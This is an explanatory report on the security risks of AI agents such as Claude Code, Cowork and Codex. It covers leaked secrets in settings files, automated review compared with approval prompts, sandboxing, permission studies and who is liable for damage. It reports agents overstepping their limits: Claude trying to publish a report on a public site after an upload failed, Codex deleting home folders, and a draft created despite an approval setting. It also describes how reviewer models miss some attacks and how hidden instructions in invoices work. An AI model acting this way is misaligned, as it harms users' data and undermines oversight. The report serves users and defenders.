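An app with no flaws in its code can still leak data if its maker publishes the password to its database. In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported that this had happened through the "don't ask again" option in Claude Code's permission prompts. If the user selects this option for a command that contains a password, Claude Code can save the whole command, including the password, in a settings file in the project folder. A user who then publishes the project may publish that file too.

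*Who in your business should have an AI coding agent?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub. About 1% of them (1,122) contained at least one password or other secret. The 1,379 secrets included 379 database passwords and 43 remote logins to servers. Half of the affected projects had exposed the file for at least 217 days.

Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, though one company confirmed that its key had been active. The 1% is a share of published files, so it does not measure the risk to a typical Claude Code user, who may never publish a project. Apiiro's wider search, which included older project versions, shared settings and saved conversations, found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 projects, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026).

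The problem grows as people answer more prompts this way. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* that one in ten of the larger settings files contained a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of the smallest. Apiiro examined 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code saved the full command by default.

When Claude Code first creates the file, it tries to keep it private by setting git, the program that tracks versions of a project, to leave the file out. But Heaton points out that this setting applies only on that computer and has no effect on a file that is already public. In about half of the projects Apiiro traced, a commit that listed Claude as a co-author had changed the file, so the agent may often have helped to save it with the project.

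Seven months earlier, in April, TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) had reported that a security firm found the same settings file in 428 published software packages, and that 33 of the files contained working credentials. After Apiiro's report, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic said the company was considering a way to remove secrets from the file, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026).

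Secrets can also leak outside the settings file. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits on GitHub. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool alone, because people still decide what to accept and publish, but that argument is weaker when the user has never heard of the settings file.

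When a project exposes a file containing passwords, the owner needs to change all of them. Deleting the file is not enough, because older versions of the project may still contain it.

### Spreadsheets and checks before publication

Some agent-built apps replace less secure tools. Many small organisations keep customer records in spreadsheets that staff email to each other, and anyone who receives a copy can usually read all of it. Heaton mentions an NHS trust whose Excel file contained 8,003 people's sickness records, hidden inside a summary table for almost three years. A well-built app could have shown each employee only the records they needed.

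The strength of this argument depends on what the app replaces. A flawed app that replaces a widely shared spreadsheet might not increase the risk much, but moving a paper diary into one makes the records available to anyone on the internet who finds the flaw. The audits did not record what people had used before, so they cannot show how often an app was an improvement. They do suggest that many apps never reach the public, and an app that only its maker can reach puts far fewer people at risk.

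App builders are also well placed to catch flaws before publication, because they often write, run and host the app. They could test for the groomer's flaw by requesting customer records without signing in, and block publication if the database returned any. Deng and colleagues recommend that agents check critical safeguards before an app goes live, but did not test how well this would work on a platform.

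The automated stages of their audit took about 39 minutes of computing time per app. That is manageable for one app but would add up to a lot of computing for Lovable, whose users were creating more than 100,000 apps a day in early 2026. Checking only apps that are about to go online would reduce the number of checks. False alarms are another problem, because about 44% of the possible flaws left after the researchers removed duplicates were not confirmed when checked. A platform that blocked every app with a suspected flaw would therefore stop some people from publishing for no good reason, and a non-specialist would struggle to tell which warnings were real.

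Scanners also miss secrets. Two widely used tools both failed to flag 215 of Apiiro's 1,122 files, mostly because a password inside a command can look like an ordinary word.

Organisations with technical staff can have them review an app before it goes live. In July 2026, the chief information officer of Goldman Sachs praised non-technical staff for building tools with AI and handing them to the bank's 12,000 engineers to improve. By October, the bank had restricted Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools to engineers, according to internal guidance reported by Bloomberg and cited by Heaton. The bank did not link the decision to any incident. Heaton recommends that smaller firms name a technical owner for each tool before it handles client or financial data.

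A groomer who works alone may have nobody to fill that role. Deng and colleagues advise treating vibe-coded apps as prototypes and not casually opening them to real users. If the groomer publishes the site anyway, leaving door codes out of it would limit the harm from a leak.

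## Do automatic checks and restricted access protect users better than approval prompts?

Automated review probably stops more dangerous actions than a user who clicks through permission prompts, although most of the evidence comes from programmers using one company's product. Limits on what an agent can access are more dependable, because they still apply when the agent, the reviewing model and the user all make the same mistake. But each limit covers only some kinds of harm, and a few take skill to set up.

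### What automated review looks like to the user

Suppose the owner of the 140 receipts runs the whole task in auto mode, Anthropic's automated review. The agent lists the files, runs its script and makes the monthly folders without asking. A second model reviews the riskier steps before they run. If it flags one as unsafe, that step does not run, and the agent tries another way or asks the owner. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also notifies the owner and lists recently blocked actions, and the owner can approve one of them for another try.

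In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Users cannot change either limit. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If the reviewing model gives no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

The reviewer also takes account of instructions in the conversation. If the owner writes "don't email anyone until I've checked the totals", the reviewer treats this as a reason to block the email, and the agent cannot lift the restriction by deciding that the totals look fine. But the reviewer reads the restriction from the conversation each time, so it can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Summer Yue's instruction to wait seems to have been lost in much the same way. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks a chosen tool or command in every mode.

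According to OpenAI, automated review in Codex covers only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as using the internet or changing a file outside the workspace. Anything the agent does inside the workspace goes ahead with no extra check, and that could include deleting receipts. However, Codex recommends a read-only setting for folders without version control, which is where most people keep their receipts. In that setting, it needs approval for every edit and command.

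### Who now gets it by default

Anthropic first released auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March as a preview for Team subscribers, and made it generally available on 10 July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). OpenAI released its version for Codex in late April. Until then, Codex users had to choose between frequent approvals and full access, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

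On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*, 9to5Mac). On 22 October, it announced that new sessions in most of its Claude apps would start in auto mode from the following week. The table shows the defaults by late November.

| Product | How a new session starts |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor, recent versions | Auto mode, on every plan |
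| Combined Claude chat and Cowork, on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | Auto mode |
| Combined Claude chat and Cowork, on Enterprise plans | Manual approval |
| Codex | Works freely in its workspace, asks the user before going beyond it |
| ChatGPT Work in the desktop app, on local files | Same as Codex |

Large companies, which usually have technical staff, therefore start with manual approval in Cowork, while individual subscribers start with automated review. Anthropic said in August that it was holding back the change for Enterprise customers to give administrators time to review it, but individual subscribers have no administrator to review it for them.

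Users of the ChatGPT desktop app must enable automated review in settings and then select it themselves, according to OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language guide to permissions. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* says that the option appears in the menu as "Approve for me" and does not replace every prompt. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may show a card describing the action when it acts in a connected account. Someone who gives ChatGPT Work a task by voice on the web or a phone still has to approve actions on the screen, because OpenAI does not support spoken approval there.

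Anthropic has published safety figures only for Claude Code, but the October change reached many more people who do not program. Anthropic says it used what it learned from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in all its products. That is reasonable, but it does not show how well the review works on office tasks. Most actions on Claude Code's default block list involve code, servers and login keys, whereas a Cowork user might worry more about emailing a client too soon.

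Approval prompts might also protect users better in Cowork than in Claude Code. The paid developers in Anthropic's experiment rarely refused dangerous commands, but people in Ting Yan's study refused most overreaching requests when these were described in plain language. If Cowork's prompts are more like the ones in Yan's study, automated review could have a smaller advantage there.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

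Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. From May to June 2026, it took Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model then gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if its severity was at least 7, the rating for deleting rows from a working business database. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested.

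These percentages cover only sessions that the safety system flagged, so they do not mean that one manual session in 16 ends in serious harm. They also cannot show which mode caused more harm per session unless the system flagged both modes equally often. For example, if people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode and the system flagged 200 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the published percentages would give about 13 harmful manual sessions and 24 harmful auto mode sessions. Auto mode has the higher rate of harm per session whenever the system flags it more than about 2.6 times as often as manual mode.

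Anthropic's article does not explain what causes a session to be flagged. A deletion attempt that auto mode blocked might trigger a flag, which would add harmless sessions to the auto mode group and lower its percentage. The article also omits the number of flagged sessions, so readers can't judge how much of the gap could be chance.

Another problem is that users chose their own mode. Auto mode was still a preview in May and June, so its users had chosen to turn it on. People working on a live database may have kept manual approval because the work was delicate, and their mistakes would have been more serious in any mode. Auto mode now works only with newer models. If that was already true in the spring, the manual group may also have included more sessions with older models that made more mistakes. On the other hand, people who tried the preview may have given their agents bigger and riskier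 jobs, which would make auto mode look worse than it is.

Some of the "manually approved" sessions may have involved little approval. About half of active command-line users had an allow rule in June, and Anthropic does not say whether it excluded sessions in which such rules let commands run without a prompt. If it didn't, the comparison is with manual approval as people actually use it, and is weaker evidence about how well prompts work when people read them.

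Having a model grade the sessions could also favour auto mode. If the reviewing model lets an action through because it looks harmless, a similar model grading the session later may make the same mistake. Manual approvals raise a different problem, because the grader has to decide whether clicking "yes" counts as asking for the action. Anthropic does not report having people check the grades.

The severity scale was also made for companies, with 10 meaning irreversible harm to a whole company, so it is unclear where the loss of 15 years of family photographs would rank. The comparison supports Anthropic's claim that auto mode did no worse than manual approval among these programmers, but it is weak evidence about the size of the benefit and provides almost no evidence about people using Cowork at home.

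### Limiting the damage in advance

Other protections do not require anyone to judge each action. The table shows how they apply to the receipts task, in which the agent makes a spreadsheet, tidies the folder and emails the bookkeeper.

| Protection | What it stops | What can still happen | What it costs the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that limits writing and internet access | A script changing the tax folder or uploading it to an unapproved address | Deleted receipts, wrong totals, an email sent through a connector | Nothing to set up in Codex, some technical setup in Claude Code |
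| Access to one folder of copies | Loss of the originals, access to the tax folder | A leak of the receipts, wrong totals, a bad email | A few minutes and no technical skill |
| Separate computer account for the agent | Access to the main account's private files and saved logins | Damage to anything the owner copies across | A second installation, and moving files back and forth |
| Separate email account | Deletion or theft of the owner's main mail | A bad email from the second address | Forwarding receipts and telling the bookkeeper |
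| Drafts only, with sending blocked | Any email that the owner has not sent personally | Deleted receipts, errors the owner misses in the draft | A setting to find, and a click for each email |
| Backup the agent cannot reach | Permanent loss of receipts | Leaks, wrong totals, sent emails | A drive or paid service, and some upkeep |

A Codex fault in July shows the kind of damage a sandbox can prevent. While trying to set up a temporary folder, the agent deleted users' home folders, which hold their personal files. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* reports that, according to OpenAI's engineering lead for Codex, this happened only on Macs where the user had turned on full access. This is the company's own account, but it is consistent with the default sandbox, which stops commands from changing files outside the workspace.

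The sandbox is somewhat inconvenient. In the receipts example, Codex would need to ask before downloading the code for making spreadsheets, because that uses the internet. TechFinitive tried ChatGPT Work with its default permissions and found that it asked for permission "to an almost irritating level" before writing files or opening apps, though the reviewer still preferred this to full access.

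Sandboxing has been harder for Claude Code users. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) called it "safe but high-maintenance" in March, because users had to configure each new ability. By November, auto mode could do some of this configuration. The agent lists the internet addresses a command needs, and the reviewing model checks them along with the command. If it approves, those addresses are opened for that command only. This is much easier for newcomers, but the sandbox's boundary now depends partly on a model's judgement.

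Cowork runs the code it writes on Anthropic's servers, so a faulty script cannot freely access files on the owner's laptop. Anthropic warns that this isolation does not limit what Claude can do through connected folders and accounts, so it is still worth giving Claude a folder of copies instead of the originals. The copies do not help if the owner turns on computer use, which is not confined to connected folders.

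In Claude Code's auto mode, a prompt now appears the first time the agent's file tools try to read something outside the working folder. The owner can refuse that read and also block all later ones. If the agent tried to open the tax folder by mistake, the prompt would be easy to understand because it concerns a place on the computer, not a command. The block applies only to the file tools, so the owner would still need the sandbox to restrict a program such as `make_sheet.py`.

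On most computers, an agent run from a second ordinary account cannot open the first account's private files. This protection is strong and requires no knowledge of commands, but few people will want to switch accounts for a small task such as sorting receipts. Email is easier to separate. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's permissions apply separately to each connected account, so someone with two mailboxes can give them different settings.

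Email drafts have an advantage over permission prompts when the owner is busy. The email stays unsent if the owner ignores either one, but clicking "Allow" just to dismiss a prompt sends it. Owners can still send drafts without reading them, and 40 payment reminders would mean 40 drafts to review.

Cowork users can set a connector's tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". "Needs approval" produces a prompt in Manual mode, but in auto mode, according to Anthropic, it means that Claude decides. A user who marks the sending tool "Needs approval" and stays in auto mode, the default, may therefore never see a prompt. "Blocked" works in every mode, so the safest way to get drafts only is to block sending and allow drafting, if the connector has a separate tool for each.

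The effect of "Always allow" is less clear. According to one Anthropic help article, in auto mode Claude still decides about tools that write or delete. According to another, tools set to "Always allow" get no review unless the connector marks them as destructive. A connector might or might not mark a tool that sends email this way, so users should not rely on a review after choosing this setting.

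Backups can restore files after mistakes that the other protections miss, but they can't undo other kinds of damage. Programmers have some extra protection. Before certain destructive commands, Claude Code checks for unsaved changes in git, the version-tracking program, and reports the result to the reviewing model. A folder of receipts is unlikely to be in git, so its owner probably wouldn't benefit from this check.

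Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also lists things that Claude may never do in the browser, even if the user approves them, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting emails or files. Users don't have to set up these bans, but the bans rule out some errands that people may want done. The list also bans following instructions found in emails or web pages. A model has to use judgement to recognise such instructions, so the list is not as firm as a sandbox.

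### What users cannot control or see

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a 2026 workshop paper, Michael and Roesner of the University of Washington tested permission settings in five commercial agents. Where the product allowed it, they gave each agent access to a test email account or a local folder. They had the agent do the same task under each available setting, then revoked its access and checked whether the access was gone. They ran the tests in May and June, before the defaults changed.

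The researchers set email drafting to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, but it created a draft without asking. The browser's log recorded that no approval was required. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect a prompt. The only other options were to always allow drafts or to block them, so users could not require a prompt.

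The researchers could not withdraw Cowork's permission to read or delete files in a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions kept it and could use it again if reopened. To remove it permanently, users had to use the operating system's controls or uninstall the app. Anthropic has since moved Cowork's tasks to its own servers, so this may have changed.

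The other three agents came from OpenAI. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval before every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on OpenAI's computers, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. Codex was the clearest of the five, with an automated review that users could turn on and off. But the review applied to every tool in a session or to none, so the owner of the receipts could not let it handle approvals for file work while still making the decision about email herself or himself.

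Michael and Roesner also examined 21 proposed systems, mostly from research papers, that let individual users set their own permissions. They looked for three qualities:

- little work for the user
- precisely defined rules
- enforcement by ordinary software or the user, without relying on a model's judgement

No system had all three. The first and third probably matter most for someone without technical training, and five systems had both. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, though most of the commercial products did. A better design seems possible, but nobody has a finished one that companies could adopt as is.

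### Inattentive users or opaque reviewers

The argument for automated review is that people approve nearly every prompt and miss more problems as a session goes on, and many turn prompts off. Automated review would add a check for people who have turned prompts off. It should also help people who can't read a command like `rm Receipts/*copy*`, because their approval provides little protection.

Anthropic reports that when an upload to an internal drive failed at its own offices, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. An agent that could not attach the owner's spreadsheet to an email might try a similar workaround, and an owner watching for the word "sent" could easily approve it.

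Outside tests also give some support. In the Trajectory Labs test, no attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. Apollo Research tried new artificial attacks on a strengthened auto mode, which caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

It is harder to tell how often the reviewer blocks legitimate actions. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one block, which Anthropic takes as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But the figure doesn't show how many of those blocks were correct, and a non-specialist who sees one may be unable to tell.

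The case against automated review is that users have to trust a judgement they can't inspect. They can read the rules, since Claude Code prints the full list on command and OpenAI publishes its default reviewer policy with the Codex source code. But few office workers will read either one, and the rules don't let anyone predict how a model will apply them to a particular folder. Auto mode usually gives the agent the name of the rule but no written explanation when it blocks an action, and the user may see nothing when it wrongly allows one.

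The companies also benefit from fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans deliver about 25% more code changes, and it sells models intended to run unattended for hours. This commercial interest is a good reason to want an independent test of its safety figures, especially on office tasks, though it does not make them wrong.

Even with better models, automatic checks would be limited because the right decision often depends on the user. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would frustrate someone who uses a specialist travel agency, and would be too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number. Similarly, an automatic reviewer could confirm that emailing the spreadsheet to the bookkeeper matches the request, but it could not detect that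 the owner had just fallen out with the bookkeeper.

Anthropic advises Cowork users to consider manual approval for money, messages sent in their name and important files. Its own experiment found people very bad at refusing dangerous commands, but they do better when prompts are few and easy to understand. Approving one payment that you are already thinking about is also very different from approving the last of dozens of commands. Automated review could handle the routine steps and leave users only the decisions that depend on what they want. With the current defaults, Cowork users have to set this up themselves.

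Restricted access makes the choice between automatic checks and approval prompts less important. Suppose the owner gives the agent only copies of the receipts, blocks the sending tool, leaves computer use off and keeps a backup. A wrong decision by the reviewer could still produce a bad spreadsheet or leak some receipts, but it could not destroy the originals or send anything from the owner's email account.

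## Who is responsible when an agent causes damage?

When an agent causes damage, the person who ran it usually bears most of the cost. Anthropic's terms make users responsible for everything the agent does, and data protection law places the main duties for an app on whoever runs it. New EU product liability rules, which cover products marketed after 9 December 2026, will give some users a claim against the maker. Proposals in the US Congress would mostly help people harmed by someone else's agent.

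Responsibility depends on what was lost and whose it was. An agent tidying a home computer might delete its user's family photographs, or the dog groomer's agent-built booking site might let a stranger download customers' addresses and door codes. The table shows who would probably be responsible in each case in Europe, where the rules are clearest.

| Who | Agent deletes its user's files | Agent-built app leaks customers' data |
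|---|---|---|
| The user | Bears the loss, unless the law overrides the maker's terms | Answers to the customers and the regulator |
| The employer, if the user was at work | Bears the loss of its own files | Answers to the customers and the regulator in the user's place |
| The agent's maker | Owes little under its terms, but may owe compensation for private files | Usually has no direct duty to the customers |
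| The hosting platform | Has no role, unless a storage service still holds copies | Must protect its own systems and follow its contract with the app's owner |

### What users agree to

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover Claude Code and Cowork users on the Free, Pro and Max plans. The terms make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning the things the service does on the user's behalf, such as operating software or processing data. This applies whether or not the user approved the action, so if auto mode allows a deletion that the user never saw, the user is still responsible for it under the contract.

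The terms also limit what a user can claim. They exclude liability for damages of any kind, including damage caused by negligence. If that exclusion fails, they cap Anthropic's total liability at $100 or the user's payments over the previous six months, whichever is greater. Under that cap, someone paying $20 a month could claim at most $120 for losing 15 years of photographs.

The OpenAI consumer terms that took effect outside Europe in December 2024 had a similar cap of $100 or 12 months of payments for the service involved. At $20 a month, 12 months of payments comes to $240. Neither amount would pay for much professional data recovery.

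Anthropic's terms warn that actions may not "operate as you intended" and tell users not to rely on them without checking independently. A user can follow that advice with a spreadsheet by checking it before sending it to the bookkeeper, but a deleted file is gone before the user can check the result.

The groomer is in a worse position because the terms require users to cover Anthropic's losses and legal fees from claims about products they build with the service. The groomer's customers never agreed to these terms, so the cap does not bind them, and they could try to sue Anthropic directly. Anthropic could then ask the groomer to pay its costs, even if Anthropic's agent had written the faulty code.

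Courts may not enforce all of these limits. Anthropic acknowledges in its terms that some jurisdictions do not allow them, and it has a separate version for people who contract with its Irish company. Courts in the EU and the UK can strike out unfair terms under consumer law. But few people will go to court over a small loss such as a folder of recipes, so the terms may discourage claims that would have succeeded.

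Loyal Agents, a research project that compares AI companies' terms, found that xAI's consumer terms also required users to accept the risk and capped the company's liability. Companies could choose to accept more responsibility. The project points out that a company building an agent on someone else's model can promise its customers more than the model's maker does. For example, an app builder could promise to restore any database its agent deletes.

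### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer cannot remove this right through its terms, so the $100 cap would not apply to a valid claim.

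The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An agent installed in October 2026 would fall under the older rules at first. A major update could bring it under the new ones, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new from the date of the change. Agents change so often that lawyers will probably argue about which updates are substantial modifications.

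EU countries had until the same date to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, a person there generally cannot sue a company under the directive alone, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it where they can. The directive does not apply in Great Britain, whose product liability law dates from 1987 and was written with physical goods in mind.

Lost data counts as damage under the directive, but only if the data was not used for professional purposes. Family photographs would qualify, but the 140 receipts might not, because an owner who sends them to a bookkeeper is probably running a business. Companies cannot claim, because the directive gives the right to compensation only to individuals.

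Even a claim for photographs could be worth little. The directive covers the cost of recovering files, and a person who can get them back for free may have no loss to claim. Nick Davidov, whose photographs Apple's storage service had kept for 30 days, would probably be in that position. When photographs are permanently lost, most of their value is sentimental, and whether a court can award money for that depends on national law.

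The user would also have to show that the agent was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. Davidov had agreed to let the agent delete temporary Office files. A maker could argue that the user approved the command, and the user could reply that the prompt described something harmless while the script deleted something else. The user's argument seems stronger given what people ordinarily expect, but no court has yet applied the new test to a coding agent.

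If a case is so technical that proving the defect would be excessively difficult for the user, a court can presume the defect once the user has shown that it is likely. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, which could include its records of what the agent did. However, they can reduce compensation if the user was partly at fault, and it is unclear whether having no backup would count as fault.

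An attacker's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim. If a hidden instruction in an invoice made a defective agent delete private files, the maker could not use the fact that a criminal wrote the invoice to pay the victim less. This helps users considerably, since they can rarely identify the attacker.

Users of OpenClaw may have nobody to claim compensation from. The directive excludes free, open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. A company that sold access to the model behind the agent might still be liable, but the user would have to show that the model caused the damage.

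### Who answers for a leaky app

The product liability rules do little for the groomer's customers, because the directive distinguishes leaked data from destroyed data. Their main protection is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has a close British equivalent. The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which for the booking site is the groomer.

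A controller must take security measures that suit the risk. After a leak, the groomer would normally have 72 hours from learning of it to notify the regulator, and would also have to tell customers if the risk to them was high, as it probably would be with door codes. Customers could claim compensation for financial loss or distress. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so these duties would apply to a business's booking site but not to a family's private chore app.

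The duty applies even to people who can't write code. A court or regulator might consider what a small business could reasonably have done, but the groomer chose to collect the addresses and put them online. In a related 2024 case, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice about fares that its website chatbot gave a customer. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

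The hosting platform is usually a "processor", which handles data on the controller's behalf. It must secure its own systems, and customers can claim against it if it breaks the GDPR's duties for processors. A missing database rule inside the groomer's app is harder to blame on the host. With an app builder such as Lovable, however, one company may have both written and hosted the code, so it can less easily argue that someone else caused the flaw.

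Under the GDPR, the maker of an agent that only wrote the code may be neither a controller nor a processor of the customers' data. The regulation only encourages software producers to design products that protect data. The groomer could try to recover money from the maker under their contract, but the same cap would apply, and so would the promise to cover the maker's costs.

### Draft laws in the United States

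The United States has no federal law that settles who pays when an agent causes damage. Injured people rely mostly on state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Several proposals would change this, but none has become law.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. The discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It might not help someone whose agent deleted their own photographs, because that person is the user rather than a third party. Davidov's wife might have a better claim than he would, since the photographs were hers and she did not run the agent.

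It is less certain that the groomer's customers could use the clause. They are third parties, but a stranger took their data through code that an agent had written earlier. A court would have to decide whether writing insecure code is an action "against" the people whose data it later exposes.

The sponsors' announcement of the bill, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but does not mention the liability clause. Penalties could discourage carelessness, but they would not by themselves compensate people who suffer losses.

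The sponsors were still seeking comments on the text in November, and as of 4 December the bill had one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until the middle of 2028.

Two other drafts deal with responsibility more directly. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, October 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan that would help third parties bring claims against the developer of an agent that harmed them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a duty of care). That draft would also override state AI laws, whereas the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections.

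### How employers decide

Employers are usually responsible to outsiders for what their staff do at work, so they have good reason to set their own rules. If a salon employee built the booking site as part of the job, the salon would be the data controller. If the agent deleted the salon's accounts, the salon would bear the loss, and the EU directive would not help because the data was for professional use.

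Goldman Sachs praised non-technical staff's use of coding agents in July but limited the tools to engineers in October. According to Heaton, traders and bankers had used them to monitor clients' trading and model positions. "Strats", who work between trading, research and software engineering, kept their access.

The bank has not linked the change to an incident. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the bank considers factors "including productivity and risk management" before deciding who keeps a tool.

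Cornelißen (2026), in *Goldman Sachs*, reports that the restriction has slowed the affected teams' work and that they have no internal replacement for now. He argues that the problem lies more in rules and training than in who has access. That is plausible, but training has limits too, since most of Anthropic's paid developers approved a dangerous command that they could presumably have understood.

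OpenAI took the opposite approach with its own staff, giving even lawyers and recruiters unlimited use of Codex along with training. Companies without OpenAI's expertise can combine wide access with technical controls, such as the administrator settings on Anthropic's Enterprise plan.

Heaton warns that Goldman, a regulated bank with 12,000 engineers, is no model for a firm of 40 people, but thinks smaller firms should follow it in making a decision at all. If a firm makes no decision, staff may use personal subscriptions for work. The employer would still be responsible for its customers' data, but the employee would hold the contract with the agent's maker. Anthropic's terms allow it to link an account opened with a work email address to the employer's account, where an administrator may be able to monitor it. The employer has no such control over an account opened with a private address.

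### Official guidance

Government advice on agents has mostly addressed people who build or administer them. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to limit the damage a successful attack can do. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked industry and researchers for evidence on how to secure AI agents, but its request included no guidance for non-specialists.

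In February 2026, when OpenClaw was spreading quickly, China's industry ministry warned that badly configured copies could expose people to attacks and data leaks. It recommended checking whether the agent was reachable from the internet and tightening its permissions. The advice was sensible, but someone who had installed OpenClaw by following a video might not know how to do either.

Older advice for small firms is easier to act on. The National Cyber Security Centre tells small businesses to back up important data and keep the copy separate from the computer. It wrote this with theft and malware in mind, but a disconnected backup protects files just as well from an agent. A court could consider such guidance when judging whether a business took reasonable care, though the guidance does not determine who pays.

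### Who should bear the duty

One argument for putting more of the duty on makers is that some users cannot judge the risk of an agent's actions. Telling a person who cannot read the command `rm Receipts/*copy*` to check what the agent does requires a skill they bought the agent to replace. Makers write the prompts, choose the default settings and see failures across millions of sessions, while a user may see only one failure, after it has happened.

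Makers can also often prevent the damage more cheaply than users can. A company could have its agent move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, and that one change would protect every user who updated. Without it, millions of people would have to learn what an asterisk does in a delete command. Lawyers and economists have long argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, which for this kind of deletion is usually the maker.

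Those who think users should be responsible reply that users decide what the agent can reach and what it should do. The maker does not know that a folder holds the only copy of someone's photographs. GitHub made a version of this argument when it declined to treat the Copilot leak as a vulnerability. If makers had to pay for every loss, they might block useful tasks or raise prices, and careful users would help pay for losses that careless users caused.

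The price objection depends on how often agents cause losses, and nobody has published that rate. If one user in 100,000 lost something worth $2,000 each year, full compensation would cost two cents per user per year. At one user in a thousand, it would cost $2, before legal fees and false claims. Either amount would be affordable on a paid plan, but business losses could be far larger, and the provider of a free agent has no subscription income to cover them.

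The argument that users are responsible because they chose the risk is strongest when they made a real choice. Someone who turns on bypass mode after a clear warning, on a computer with no backup, has accepted a risk that the maker advised against. The argument is much weaker for someone who kept the default settings and connected a folder because the app suggested it. Choosing a folder shows only that the user wanted the agent to work there. Few people who ask an agent to tidy a folder mean to accept the loss of everything in it.

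A fair division of responsibility would make users responsible for precautions they can understand, such as keeping a backup and connecting only the folders a task needs. Makers would be responsible for harmful actions that an agent takes under its default settings and that the user neither asked for nor could have recognised. Courts would still face hard cases, especially when a request had two reasonable meanings, but they already divide blame this way after other accidents.

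The groomer's customers complicate this division because they chose neither the agent nor its settings. They need someone they can identify and claim from, which is a good reason to keep the groomer responsible to them. But Deng and colleagues found that agents often leave out safeguards nobody requested, and sometimes identify a risk without fixing it. In such cases, the groomer should be able to recover the cost from the maker or the app builder. Anthropic's current terms instead require the groomer to cover Anthropic's costs.
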